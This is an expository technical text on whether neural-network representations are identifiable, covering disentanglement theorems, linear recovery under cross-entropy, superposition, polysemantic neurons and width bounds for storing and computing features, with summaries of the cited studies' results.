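The freedom to rotate a network matters because another training run could have ended at the rotated version, even though a finished network's weights are fixed. A ReLU neuron cannot output negative values, which reduces this freedom. For example, it cannot output z₁ − z₂ for a cow whose coat value exceeds its horn value. Mixtures with positive weights, such as z₁ + z₂/2, remain possible. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) points out that two neurons can also always swap places if their connections move with them.

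### What unlabelled data leave open

Statisticians met this problem long before deep learning, in factor analysis, which explains a set of measurements as weighted sums of a few unobserved factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that the data cannot determine the factors' rotation if the factors are normally distributed. On a scatter plot, two independent normal factors with equal spread form a round cloud that looks the same after a rotation, whereas two independent uniform factors form a square, which looks different when rotated. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses such differences to recover non-normal factors from weighted sums.

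The trick fails when the mixing is nonlinear, as it must be for photographs. Hyvärinen and Pajunen, in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998, full version 1999), proved that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions. Their proof uses the fact that any two variables x₁ and x₂ can be combined into a new variable that is independent of x₁. For instance, one can group the photographs by their value of x₁ and replace x₂ with its percentile within each group. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in every group, so x₁ carries no information about them. This makes x₁ one of two independent components, though it could be the brightness of a single pixel. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this case absurd, because any observed variable could then pass as an independent component.

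Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about *disentanglement*, the attempt to learn a representation in which each coordinate follows one factor. If z consists of two or more independent factors and has a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but each coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor nearly everywhere. One such function stretches each factor until its distribution is normal, rotates the result by 45 degrees and reverses the stretch. Non-normal factors no longer help because a nonlinear mixing function can include the stretching.

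Two different processes could have produced the photographs. One samples z and renders a picture from it. The other samples f(z), inverts f to recover z, and renders the same picture. Both produce the same collection of photographs, so a method that has only the photographs cannot distinguish the two processes. If its representation is disentangled with respect to one process, it is entangled with respect to the other.

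The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen method exploits. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images with known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. With a new seed but the same dataset and measure, the settings that scored best in one run matched or beat a random choice in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 54.9% when the dataset and the measure both changed. Telling a good run from a bad one required the true factors, which users of these methods don't have. The images were simple and the methods are now old, but this difficulty follows directly from the theorem.

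Joshi and colleagues apply the same lesson to sparse autoencoders, which also learn without labels. Their units need not be unique, even when people can interpret them. The missing information has to come from another source, such as the order of video frames, pairs of examples that differ in a few respects, or labels. It also has to vary in the right way. Joshi and colleagues note that if the sentiment and topic of a text always change together, even a method with a guarantee will recover a quantity that represents neither one separately.

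### How labels narrow the choice

Write wₖ·f(x) for the score of class k, where f(x) is the last hidden layer's activation vector for input x and wₖ the readout weights for that class. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. When one compares two classes, the total cancels:

log [p(k|x) / p(j|x)] = (wₖ − wⱼ)·f(x).

Roeder and colleagues showed that if two networks have identical output probabilities, their activation vectors f(x) and f′(x) are related by an invertible matrix A. Each pair of classes gives one linear equation between the two vectors. If the layer has M neurons and the differences between the classes' readout weight vectors include M linearly independent ones, the equations have one solution, f′(x) = Af(x).

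This requires at least M + 1 classes. The animal classifier has three classes, which give only two independent differences, and its last hidden layer needs 16. ResNet-50 also falls short, with 2,048 numbers in its last hidden layer and only a thousand ImageNet categories. Language models easily meet the requirement because they choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and have far fewer dimensions.

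Two networks can agree with each other without either having recovered the factors behind the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, closed this gap for one model of the data. In their model, the factors of each picture form a point z on a sphere in d dimensions. Each class has a central vector vₖ of length one, and its members cluster around it with density

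p(z|k) ∝ exp(κ vₖ·z),

where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. A continuous process then turns z into a picture without ever mapping two points to the same one. The class vectors must be numerous and varied enough that their differences span the space.

When classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the log ratio of two classes' true probabilities κ(vₖ − vⱼ)·z, which is linear in the factors. *Cross-entropy* training penalises a network by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. At that point (wₖ − wⱼ)·f(x) must equal the true log ratio, up to an overall scale, for every pair of classes. Solving these equations gives f(x) as a linear function of z. The labels need not be meaningful, since Reizinger and colleagues first proved the result for networks that learn to give every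 training picture its own label.

In simulations with class labels, a linear readout of the representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the latent factors when there were five, 97.2% when there were ten, and 82.1% when there were twenty. With five factors and tightly clustered classes (κ = 50), it explained only 65.5%, even though this case satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Replacing the cluster shape with a normal distribution violates those assumptions but did not reduce recovery. The assumptions therefore don't reliably predict when recovery works in practice.

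Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the type of object in rendered images, then tested whether other properties could be predicted from them. In one collection, the correlation between true and predicted object size rose from 0.21 with raw pixels to 0.99 with the layers of a convolutional network. For the object's angle to the camera, it rose from 0.04 to 0.93. In another collection, horizontal position could already be predicted from the pixels with a correlation of 0.92. These comparisons did not include an untrained network, so part of the gain may come from random mixing alone, which also helped Alain and Bengio's probes. A test on ImageNet photographs did include untrained networks. Most properties that human annotators had marked could be predicted above chance from trained networks, while a few, such as unusual brightness, could be predicted from untrained ones.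 Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' categories are probably not the variables that generated the photographs.

Even complete success would not rule out the 45-degree rotation. A linear map of the factors guarantees that horn length has a direction, which supports the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. But 0.6 times horn length plus 0.8 times coat darkness also has a direction, and the theorem gives no basis for calling one a feature and not the other.

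### Four theorems about width

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study what happens when the layer is too wide or too narrow, and when training also fixes the individual factors. There are n latent factors z, and the label probabilities are

p(y|z) = softmax(Vz),

where V has one row per class. This is a *log-linear* model, because the logarithm of the ratio of any two class probabilities is linear in z. The *effective dimension* n′ is the number of independent combinations of factors that affect these ratios (the rank of V once its average row has been subtracted). The network turns each picture into m numbers h(z) and predicts softmax(Uh(z)).

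**Enough width.** If m ≥ n′, every global minimum of the cross-entropy has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = V and Uν(z) = 0.

The part Az is linear in the factors. The remainder ν(z) can be any continuous function, because the readout multiplies it by zero. Linearity is a weaker guarantee here than it sounds, because with three animals n′ is at most 2, so the labels determine at most two linear combinations of all the factors in the photographs. They determine horn length on its own only if it lies in the span of those two combinations.

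**Too little width.** If m < n′, the best encoder is generically nonlinear, meaning always except in special coincidences. The theorem assumes that the factors vary continuously over a region that includes some points where a linear encoder would output zero. Suppose the best encoder were linear. Having too few dimensions, it must map a whole line of factor values to zero, although the true label probabilities change along that line. At a minimum no small local change to h(z) can reduce the loss, which requires

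Uᵀ(predicted probabilities − true probabilities) = 0

at every point. Along the line the prediction stays constant while the true probabilities change, and the equation can hold throughout only if all classes have the same readout weights. The network would then give every class the same probability, and a different linear encoder would do better. So the best encoder cannot have been linear.

**Exact width, with an energy penalty.** A stronger result removes the rotation, at the price of many assumptions. All three dimensions must match (m = n = n′), and activations cannot be negative. The factors are non-negative too, and within each class they are independent with exponential distributions, so small values are common and large ones rare. The classes are equally frequent and have equal entropy. Among all the networks with the lowest loss and a given amount of variation within classes, training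 picks the one with the smallest average squared activation. Under these conditions

h(z) = DPz,

where P reorders the factors and D rescales each by a positive number. Every neuron then follows exactly one factor.

In the horn and coat example, the non-negativity condition already excludes z₁ − z₂. Suppose that both factors have mean 1 and variance 1 within a class. A neuron equal to z₁ has an average squared activation of 2, the variance plus the square of the mean. The mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of √2, so its average squared activation is 3. Mixing positive quantities raises the mean without adding variance, so the penalty favours unmixed neurons. Without the condition on variance, the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its activations and enlarging the readout weights.

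**Sparse factors.** The last theorem covers cases with more factors than effective dimensions. The labels depend on the factors only through n′ measurements Bz, where B is a matrix with n′ rows and n columns, and at most k factors are non-zero at once. A matrix has a *spark* of s if some set of s columns is linearly dependent but no smaller set is. If m ≥ n′ and

spark(B) > 2k,

the learned matrix A maps to zero exactly the same vectors as B, and only one set of k or fewer non-zero factors fits the part of the activation vector that the readout uses. The 2 appears because two candidate answers with k non-zero factors each can differ in up to 2k places, and the condition guarantees that no such difference disappears in the measurement.

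Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have a spark of 3, since any two are independent but all three are not. This exceeds 2, so a single active factor is recoverable. Two active factors are not recoverable because the three directions add up to zero, so setting the first two factors to 1 gives the same vector as setting the third to −1. The theory of compressed sensing addresses how many dimensions a given number of sparse factors needs.

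### How the theorems fared in experiments

Zhou and Klindt tested the width threshold using 64 classes and an effective dimension of eight. They trained linear encoders and networks with three hidden layers, with representations of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 dimensions. Below eight dimensions, the deeper networks matched the true label probabilities better than the linear encoders did for all three factor distributions tested. At eight and ten, both kinds of encoder matched them almost perfectly. This confirms that nonlinearity helps when the layer is narrow. These results don't measure how badly the nonlinearity distorts the factors, which matters more to someone fitting a probe.

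In the exact-width case, networks recovered five factors up to a linear map almost perfectly, but aligning individual neurons with factors took much longer. Without weight decay (a small penalty on large weights), only 3 of 10 runs reached an average correlation of 0.90 between neurons and their factors within a million training steps, compared with all 10 under the strongest weight decay. With weight decay, the neurons reached 0.97 even when they were allowed to go negative, so non-negative neurons may contribute less than the theorem suggests. Allowing the factors to be negative was far more damaging, and flipping their signs half the time reduced the correlation to 0.05. The experiment also penalises weights, whereas the theorem penalises activations, so the results support the general idea better than the exact mechanism.

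The sparse case used 16 factors and eight dimensions. A sparse decoder given the matrix A recovered the factors almost perfectly, while a plain linear readout recovered about half of their variance. Dictionary learning, which must estimate A from the activation vectors alone, reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time and did notably worse with two or three. Zhou and Klindt present the theorem as an explanation of why sparse autoencoders work. It explains only part of this, because it guarantees a unique answer when the dictionary is already known, and trained dictionaries are often not unique.

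The true latent factors of real data are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If interpretable units in one system have recovered latent factors, similar units should exist in other systems trained on similar data. They gave each unit an automated interpretability score and found its strongest correlation with any unit in a second system. The score and the correlation rose together in all twelve comparisons among four vision models, and more weakly among the language models GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, with 58 and 110 neurons, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant in either direction (r = 0.158 and 0.135).

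The results for vision models show that interpretable units are more likely to recur. This is only weak evidence that those units represent the variables behind the data, because a unit that detects any simple, common pattern would probably score well on both interpretability and recurrence, whether or not the pattern was one of those variables.

### Whether real training meets the assumptions

In the log-linear model no label is certain, because softmax gives every class a probability above zero. In ordinary image collections, however, nearly every image clearly belongs to one class. When a network classifies such data without error, doubling all its scores lowers the cross-entropy further, so the loss has no minimum for the theorems to describe. Neural collapse occurs in this situation and erases differences within a class that a layer linear in all the factors would keep. The poor recovery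 from Reizinger and colleagues' tightly clustered classes may be a mild form of this collapse, although they attribute it to examples crowding around the class centres.

Real training also only approaches the optimum, which may not be enough to determine the features. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two networks can both have a cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero and still have representations that no linear map relates. Their construction lengthens the readout weights and places the classes differently in the two representations. As the weights grew longer, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. At the longest setting, the similarity of their representations was still about 0.001, on a scale where 1 means linearly related.

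The proof of linear recovery depends on the log ratios of all the classes, including the unlikely ones. If a photograph is almost certainly of a cat, lowering the network's probability for "truck" from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the loss, but it changes the log ratio by almost 7. The theorem requires exact values for these tiny probabilities, which cross-entropy hardly constrains. Language models have the same problem, since often only a few next tokens are plausible.

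Nielsen and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, yet the similarity of their representations was only 0.55. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. These networks were far from optimal and their predictions differed a good deal. They therefore show only that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. In simulations, wider networks agreed more in both their predictions and their representations. Width may therefore make representations somewhat more consistent even though equal loss does not, but Nielsen and colleagues warn against relying on identifiability theorems alone.

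If a layer is narrower than the task's effective dimension, n′, the best encoder is nonlinear, and if it is wider, there is room for a remainder. Only a width of exactly n′ avoids both problems, and nobody knows n′ for a real task. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, n′ could be anything up to 49,999, while the activation vectors have perhaps a thousand numbers. If n′ is greater than the width, the theorem for narrow layers applies, and the linear structure that researchers find in language models must have some other explanation or be only approximate.

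### What the unused remainder means for interpretation

The remainder ν(z) may contain nothing, random leftovers or a perfectly clear representation of fence posts. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a simple construction. Take any representation h(x) with a readout c, append some further information q(x), and let the new readout ignore it:

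h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), with c′(h, q) = c(h).

Adding q(x) to the representation leaves every prediction the same. If q(x) is a seventeenth neuron that detects fence posts, a linear probe will now find fence posts in the animal classifier. Before the addition, it would have found none, and both results would be correct. Predictions determine a property of the representation only if every representation that could produce them has that property. They therefore don't determine whether the representation is compressed, whether it is free of irrelevant information, or whether a given concept can be read from it.

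Sevetlidis describes what one can infer from behaviour alone, but interpretability researchers usually have the weights too. In the last layer, they can remove the remainder by keeping only the part of each activation vector that lies along the readout's directions. They could then see that the fence-post neuron has no effect on the answer and is therefore not a feature, though it could become one if an engineer later trained a new readout on the same layer. Weight decay may also shrink a remainder, because the weights that produce it raise the penalty without reducing the loss. The cleaner representation would then be due to the penalty rather than the labels.

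Earlier layers are harder. The layers above them are nonlinear, so a direction that has no effect for one photograph may matter for another, and no single projection removes everything unused. The theorems about classification also offer no guarantee for earlier layers, because they all concern the representation that feeds the final readout. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem, and these are the layers usually said to represent ears, eyes and fur.

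## Why neurons mix features and when the mixture can be undone

If ears, eyes and fur each had its own neuron, a researcher could find each feature by inspecting neurons one at a time. In early work on image classifiers, researchers picked a neuron, collected the images that activated it most strongly, and looked for something the images had in common.

### Neurons against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added a control to this method. They compared the images that most activated single neurons with those that most activated random directions, which mix all the neurons of a layer with random weights. On handwritten digits and on AlexNet, the two sets looked equally coherent. In the digit network, for instance, one neuron responded most to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction to a loop at the lower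 left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and that individual neurons have no special status.

This evidence is thin. The paper gives no counts, only judgments of the images by eye, and in a late layer almost any direction would look meaningful. Once classes form separate clusters, the highest values along a direction usually come from the cluster furthest out in that direction, so the top images mostly belong to one class. Several rows of digits in the paper are nearly all 2s or all 5s, and images of the same digit will share a stroke simply because they show the same digit.

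In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues counted concepts instead of judging by eye. They counted the distinct concepts that matched at least one unit in a late layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, then rotated the layer's activation vectors at random and counted again. The next layer can undo such a rotation, so the network's outputs need not change. The count fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. If neurons matched concepts no better than other directions do, a rotation would change which concepts had a matching unit but not how many did. The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it covers.

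The neurons of these networks lined up with nameable concepts far better than random directions did, although the networks could have produced the same outputs without this alignment. This is compatible with the poor overlap scores that Freiesleben criticises, because a neuron can match "airplane" better than any random direction does and still respond to many other things.

### Neurons that respond to one class

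A neuron might respond to something easy to name but contribute little to the network's performance. Morcos and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) by silencing units and measuring how much accuracy fell. They compared this drop, which measures a unit's importance, with the unit's *class selectivity*, which is high if the unit responds strongly to one class and weakly to the rest. Selective units were no more important than the others in networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they were less important, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers.

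Overall accuracy is an insensitive measure for this purpose. ImageNet has a thousand categories, so removing a unit that is necessary for only one category can lower accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Units may also compensate for one another. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a replication that removed units both one at a time and many together. Selectivity looked mildly beneficial when many were removed together.

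Silencing units in a trained network also cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the loss that penalised class selectivity during training. They found that networks don't need class selectivity and sometimes perform better without it. In a follow-up, reducing selectivity also made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the images.

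These experiments are evidence against neurons that represent classes, but not against neurons that represent features in general. A neuron that detects horns would respond to cows, goats and antelopes, so it would score low on class selectivity even though the familiar story predicts such neurons. Leavitt and Morcos themselves cite a study by Ukita in which removing units tuned to edge orientation did more damage than removing less tuned ones.

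### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of room

One possible reason a neuron responds to both horns and fence posts is the choice of coordinates, as in the rotated network for horn length and coat darkness, where the two feature directions stayed at right angles. Rotation doesn't change the angles between feature directions, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition by those angles.

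Neurons can also mix features because of chance differences in their initial weights. Lecomte and colleagues describe this cause in a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, and a later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Their toy network receives one of n features at a time, encodes it in m neurons and rebuilds it through a ReLU. The training loss includes a penalty on the total size of the activations. For each feature, training to rebuild it increases each weight in proportion to the weight's current size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron carries the feature. This is usually the neuron that started with the largest weight for that feature, so unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, can end up on the same neuron.

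Two given features pick the same neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n−1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n−1) / (2m).

In about half of the collisions, the two features' weights on the shared neuron have the same sign, and the features interfere with each other's output until at least one of them loses the neuron. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, so the ReLU removes the interference and both features keep the neuron. With 64 features and 256 neurons, the expected result is about eight collisions and four polysemantic neurons, even though the layer has four times the neurons it needs. Experiments followed the predicted trend. Getting below one expected collision would take about 2,000 neurons, because the required width grows with the square of the number of features.

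A reader of the report objected that the toy data never contain two features at once, so features can share a neuron without hurting the network's performance. The reader predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features do rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. They also suggested, but did not test, copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

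In language models, some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs about different concepts may activate the same neuron because they share a word form. A neuron that is active for both river banks and banks that lend money may simply respond to the word "bank". Standard measures of superposition count this as a mixture of unrelated features.

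### Two features in one dimension

The best-known cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, and the smallest example stores two features in a single number. Let f₁ be 1 if a photograph contains horns and 0 otherwise, let f₂ do the same for fence posts, and let

h = f₁ − f₂.

| Features (f₁, f₂) | h | Reading of f₁: ReLU(h) | Reading of f₂: ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
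| (0,1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU readouts are right unless the photograph contains both. No readout can distinguish that case, (1,1), from a photograph containing neither, (0,0), because the two produce the same h.

Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The variance of h is then 2p(1−p), and half of it comes from each feature. The best linear readout of f₁ is p + h/2, and it explains exactly half of the variance of f₁, however rare the features are. Its trouble is that it reacts to fence posts when there are no horns. The ReLU readout is wrong about f₁ only when both features are present, which happens with probability p², so the share of variance that it explains is

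1 − p² / (p(1−p)) = 1 − p/(1−p).

For p = 0.05 this is about 95%, and for p = 0.01 about 99%. For p = 1/3 it is 50%, no better than the linear readout. When p is small, a linear probe would therefore get a mediocre score for horns even though the next layer could recover the feature almost perfectly.

Sharing also lowers the network's error. If the network stored only horns and its output for fence posts were always zero, its expected squared error would be p. With the shared code, the error is 2p², because both readings are wrong when both features are present. At p = 0.05, the error falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

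Elhage and colleagues made superposition central to interpretability research with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small autoencoders on artificial features of varying rarity and importance. The networks gave some features their own dimension, made others share dimensions, and dropped the rest. The rarer the features were, the more of them shared dimensions.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the dimensions of a layer as a budget. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, with its length included, the feature's *capacity* is

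Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, and the capacities of a layer add up to no more than its number of dimensions. Horns and fence posts get a half each in the example above. Three features at 120 degrees in a plane get two thirds each.

Within this budget, the most important features get a full dimension and the least important get nothing. Whether those in between share dimensions depends on how their values are distributed. Shi and colleagues explain that in the simplified model behind this result, sharing helps only if a feature's *kurtosis*, which measures how much of its variation comes from rare large values, exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is either present or absent passes this threshold if it is present in fewer than about 21% of inputs.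 The exact threshold applies only to that model, but it illustrates why rarity favours superposition.

### How many dimensions recovery needs

Larger layers raise the same problem with more features. Let n be the number of features, m the number of dimensions and k the largest number of features present in any one input. Feature i has strength zᵢ, between −1 and 1, and the layer adds it along a direction aᵢ, so that

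h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how large m must be if a fixed linear readout bᵢ is to recover every feature with an error below ε, whichever k features are present. The readout gives

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

The first term should equal zᵢ and the rest is interference. If every overlap bᵢ·aⱼ is smaller than ε/k, then k features together cannot cause an error above ε. Random directions of length one typically overlap by about 1/√m, so pushing the overlaps below ε/k takes a width of order k²/ε². Keeping even the worst of all the pairs below that limit adds a factor of log n. A width of

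m = O(k² log n / ε²)

is therefore enough, where O means "at most a constant times".

Cleverer directions cannot do much better. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must be at least of order

(k² / log k) × log(n/k)

for any fixed ε in the range their theorem covers. The overlaps bᵢ·aⱼ form a table with n rows and n columns, but its rank is at most m, since everything passes through m dimensions. A table with values near 1 on its diagonal and tiny values elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interfere by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then shows that some readout must suffer from at least 2k such features. At least k of them push it in the same direction, and an input that contains exactly those k produces an error above ε.

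With k fixed, the number of features n that one layer can store in linearly readable form grows exponentially with its width, so increasing n requires little extra width. Increasing the number of features present at once requires more.

A readout that treats the features jointly needs far less width. *Compressed sensing*, a technique from signal processing, searches among all the combinations of features that would produce h exactly and picks the one with the smallest total strength |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|. This recovers every combination of up to k features with a width of only

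m = O(k log(n/k)),

provided that the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. The saving comes from weighing features against one another. If horns alone account for h, the search has no reason to report the fence posts whose direction happens to overlap with horns. A linear readout for fence posts has no such information and reports the overlap.

Adding a constant and a ReLU to each linear readout cannot replace this search. Garg and colleagues show that the nearly quadratic bound still holds with these additions, even if the readout only has to detect whether a feature is present. The ReLU worked well on h = f₁ − f₂ because usually at most one feature was present, whereas the bound describes how the width must grow with k.

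All of this concerns the worst case, and the worst case may hardly ever occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes a set of k features, draws the directions at random, and asks how often a linear readout goes wrong. Positive and negative interference mostly cancel, so the total grows with √k and not with k. Without noise, the readout errs by ε or more with probability at most δ if

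m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

Suppose a network has a million features, with 20 present at a time. An error below 0.5 is enough to tell a fully present feature from an absent one. With δ = 0.01, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 dimensions. Garg and colleagues' random construction, with the same 1% chance of a bad draw, needs about 100,000 to cover every combination of 20 features. In simulations of many settings, with 40,000 trials each, Vompa's predictions of the failure rate became accurate as failures became rare. Those simulations used random directions, which a trained network may not have.

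Linear readouts can therefore work on nearly all inputs even when the layer is much too narrow to guarantee that they work on every input. This may be one reason probes succeed so often, but it is less reassuring when an adversary chooses the inputs.

Neither kind of recovery works for every arrangement of features. The three directions at 120 degrees are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, yet recovery fails when only two features are active. Compressed sensing also requires the directions aᵢ, which nobody knows for a trained network, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to estimate them.

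### Writing directions and reading directions

In this framework, a layer writes each feature along a direction aᵢ, and one reads it along a direction bᵢ. A clean reading only requires bᵢ to be at right angles to the writing directions of the other features. The writing directions don't have to be at right angles to each other, although people often say that unrelated features must be. Garg and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "happy", whose writing directions can overlap. The readings are still perfect if the reading direction for each feature is at right angles to the writing direction for the other.

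In one extreme construction, all the writing directions are nearly parallel, all the reading directions are nearly parallel, and each feature's writing direction is almost at right angles to its reading direction, yet every reading is accurate. This is possible only with long vectors. If the writing and reading vectors all have length near 1, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide, and different features must lie almost at right angles.

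The extreme case may never occur in practice, but it shows why a good probe doesn't guarantee a good intervention. A probe finds a direction for reading a feature, and if the reading directions are nearly parallel, adding one of them to an activation vector changes the reading of every feature.

### Why computing costs more than storing

A network must also compute new features from the ones it has stored, such as "cow with horns" from "cow" and "horns". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that take in features in superposition and return n new ones, also in superposition. In its main example, each new feature is true if two given inputs are both true. Computing n new features takes at least order √(n log n) neurons, while storing n features can take as few as order log n.

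The reason is easiest to see for a simpler task, putting n features into a new order. There are n! possible orders, and a network that can be set to produce any of them needs different weights for each. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(n!) bits, or roughly n log₂ n. For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million eight-bit weights, which would fill the square weight matrix of a layer about 1,500 neurons wide. Storing features avoids this requirement because the same random directions work whatever the features mean and whatever the network does with them.

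Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that sometimes make mistakes. They also construct a network that computes the pairwise combinations without errors, using order √n log n neurons, if only a fixed number of features are present at a time. The lower limit on the number of neurons is therefore nearly exact, and it implies that m neurons can compute at most order m²/log m features, although they could store exponentially many.

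The limit applies to a network design that has to handle every task of a given kind. A single task with a regular pattern could need fewer weights, so the limit is not a strict cap on the features of any one trained model. It is probably still a better guide than the storage bounds, because the network has to compute every feature that isn't already in the input. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of the number of features a network computes. For a model with billions of weights, a complete list of features would be very long.

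### Features that help one another

The width bounds treat interference as damage. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that it can improve the reading of a feature when features tend to occur together. They trained autoencoders on 1.6 million passages of text, recording for each passage which of 10,000 common words it contains. The words serve as known features. The network compresses them into a much smaller number of dimensions and then rebuilds each one as

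f̂ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + cᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if word i occurs and 0 if not, wᵢ is its direction, and cᵢ is a constant.

"December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, and their directions in the network overlap. "December" therefore raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. If a passage lists all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel. The months lie on a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. No two months are at right angles, yet a linear readout explained 98% of their variance.

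The network's reconstruction of the word "Beatles" depends even more on the other words in the passage. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network "Beatles" alone, it barely reconstructed the word. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance, and the other words improved it in 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles". When related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppress most of the false signal for it.

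Weight decay encourages this arrangement. Giving each of the n words a direction of length one, and relying on the ReLU to remove interference, requires a total squared weight of about n, while capturing only the m main patterns of co-occurrence requires about m. Accordingly, narrow layers with weight decay produced more clusters of related words than wide layers without it. The two arrangements can coexist. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout.

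Full separation is the wrong goal in a network like this. A reading of "Beatles" that ignored "Lennon" would be better separated and less accurate, and it would misdescribe how the network stores the word. But the overlap is useful only while the usual associations hold. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where the context is misleading. A feature that uses evidence from neighbouring features is least reliable in unusual combinations, which are often the ones safety researchers care about.

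But a circle or a cluster does not always indicate overlapping features. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to name the compass direction from one American city to another. Every pair of cities occurred together equally often, yet the cities formed a map in the activation space. A linear probe recovered the positions of cities it was not trained on, explaining 98% of the variance. Removing everything except the two map coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing just the coordinates lowered it to 22%. Two features, one for each coordinate, explain the map better than a thousand overlapping features for cities. Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two cases by checking whether the items occur together in the data.

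Prieto and colleagues studied text autoencoders that are much simpler than language models and use the same directions for writing and reading. They have no full theory of when a network will exploit interference and when it will filter it out. Their experiments show that helpful overlap can occur with realistic word statistics, but don't measure how common it is in large models.

### Training networks whose units mix less

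Instead of undoing the mixture, one can train a network that mixes features less from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and in their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons. The constraint also removes the freedom to rotate a layer, because a rotation would make the zero weights nonzero.

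Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

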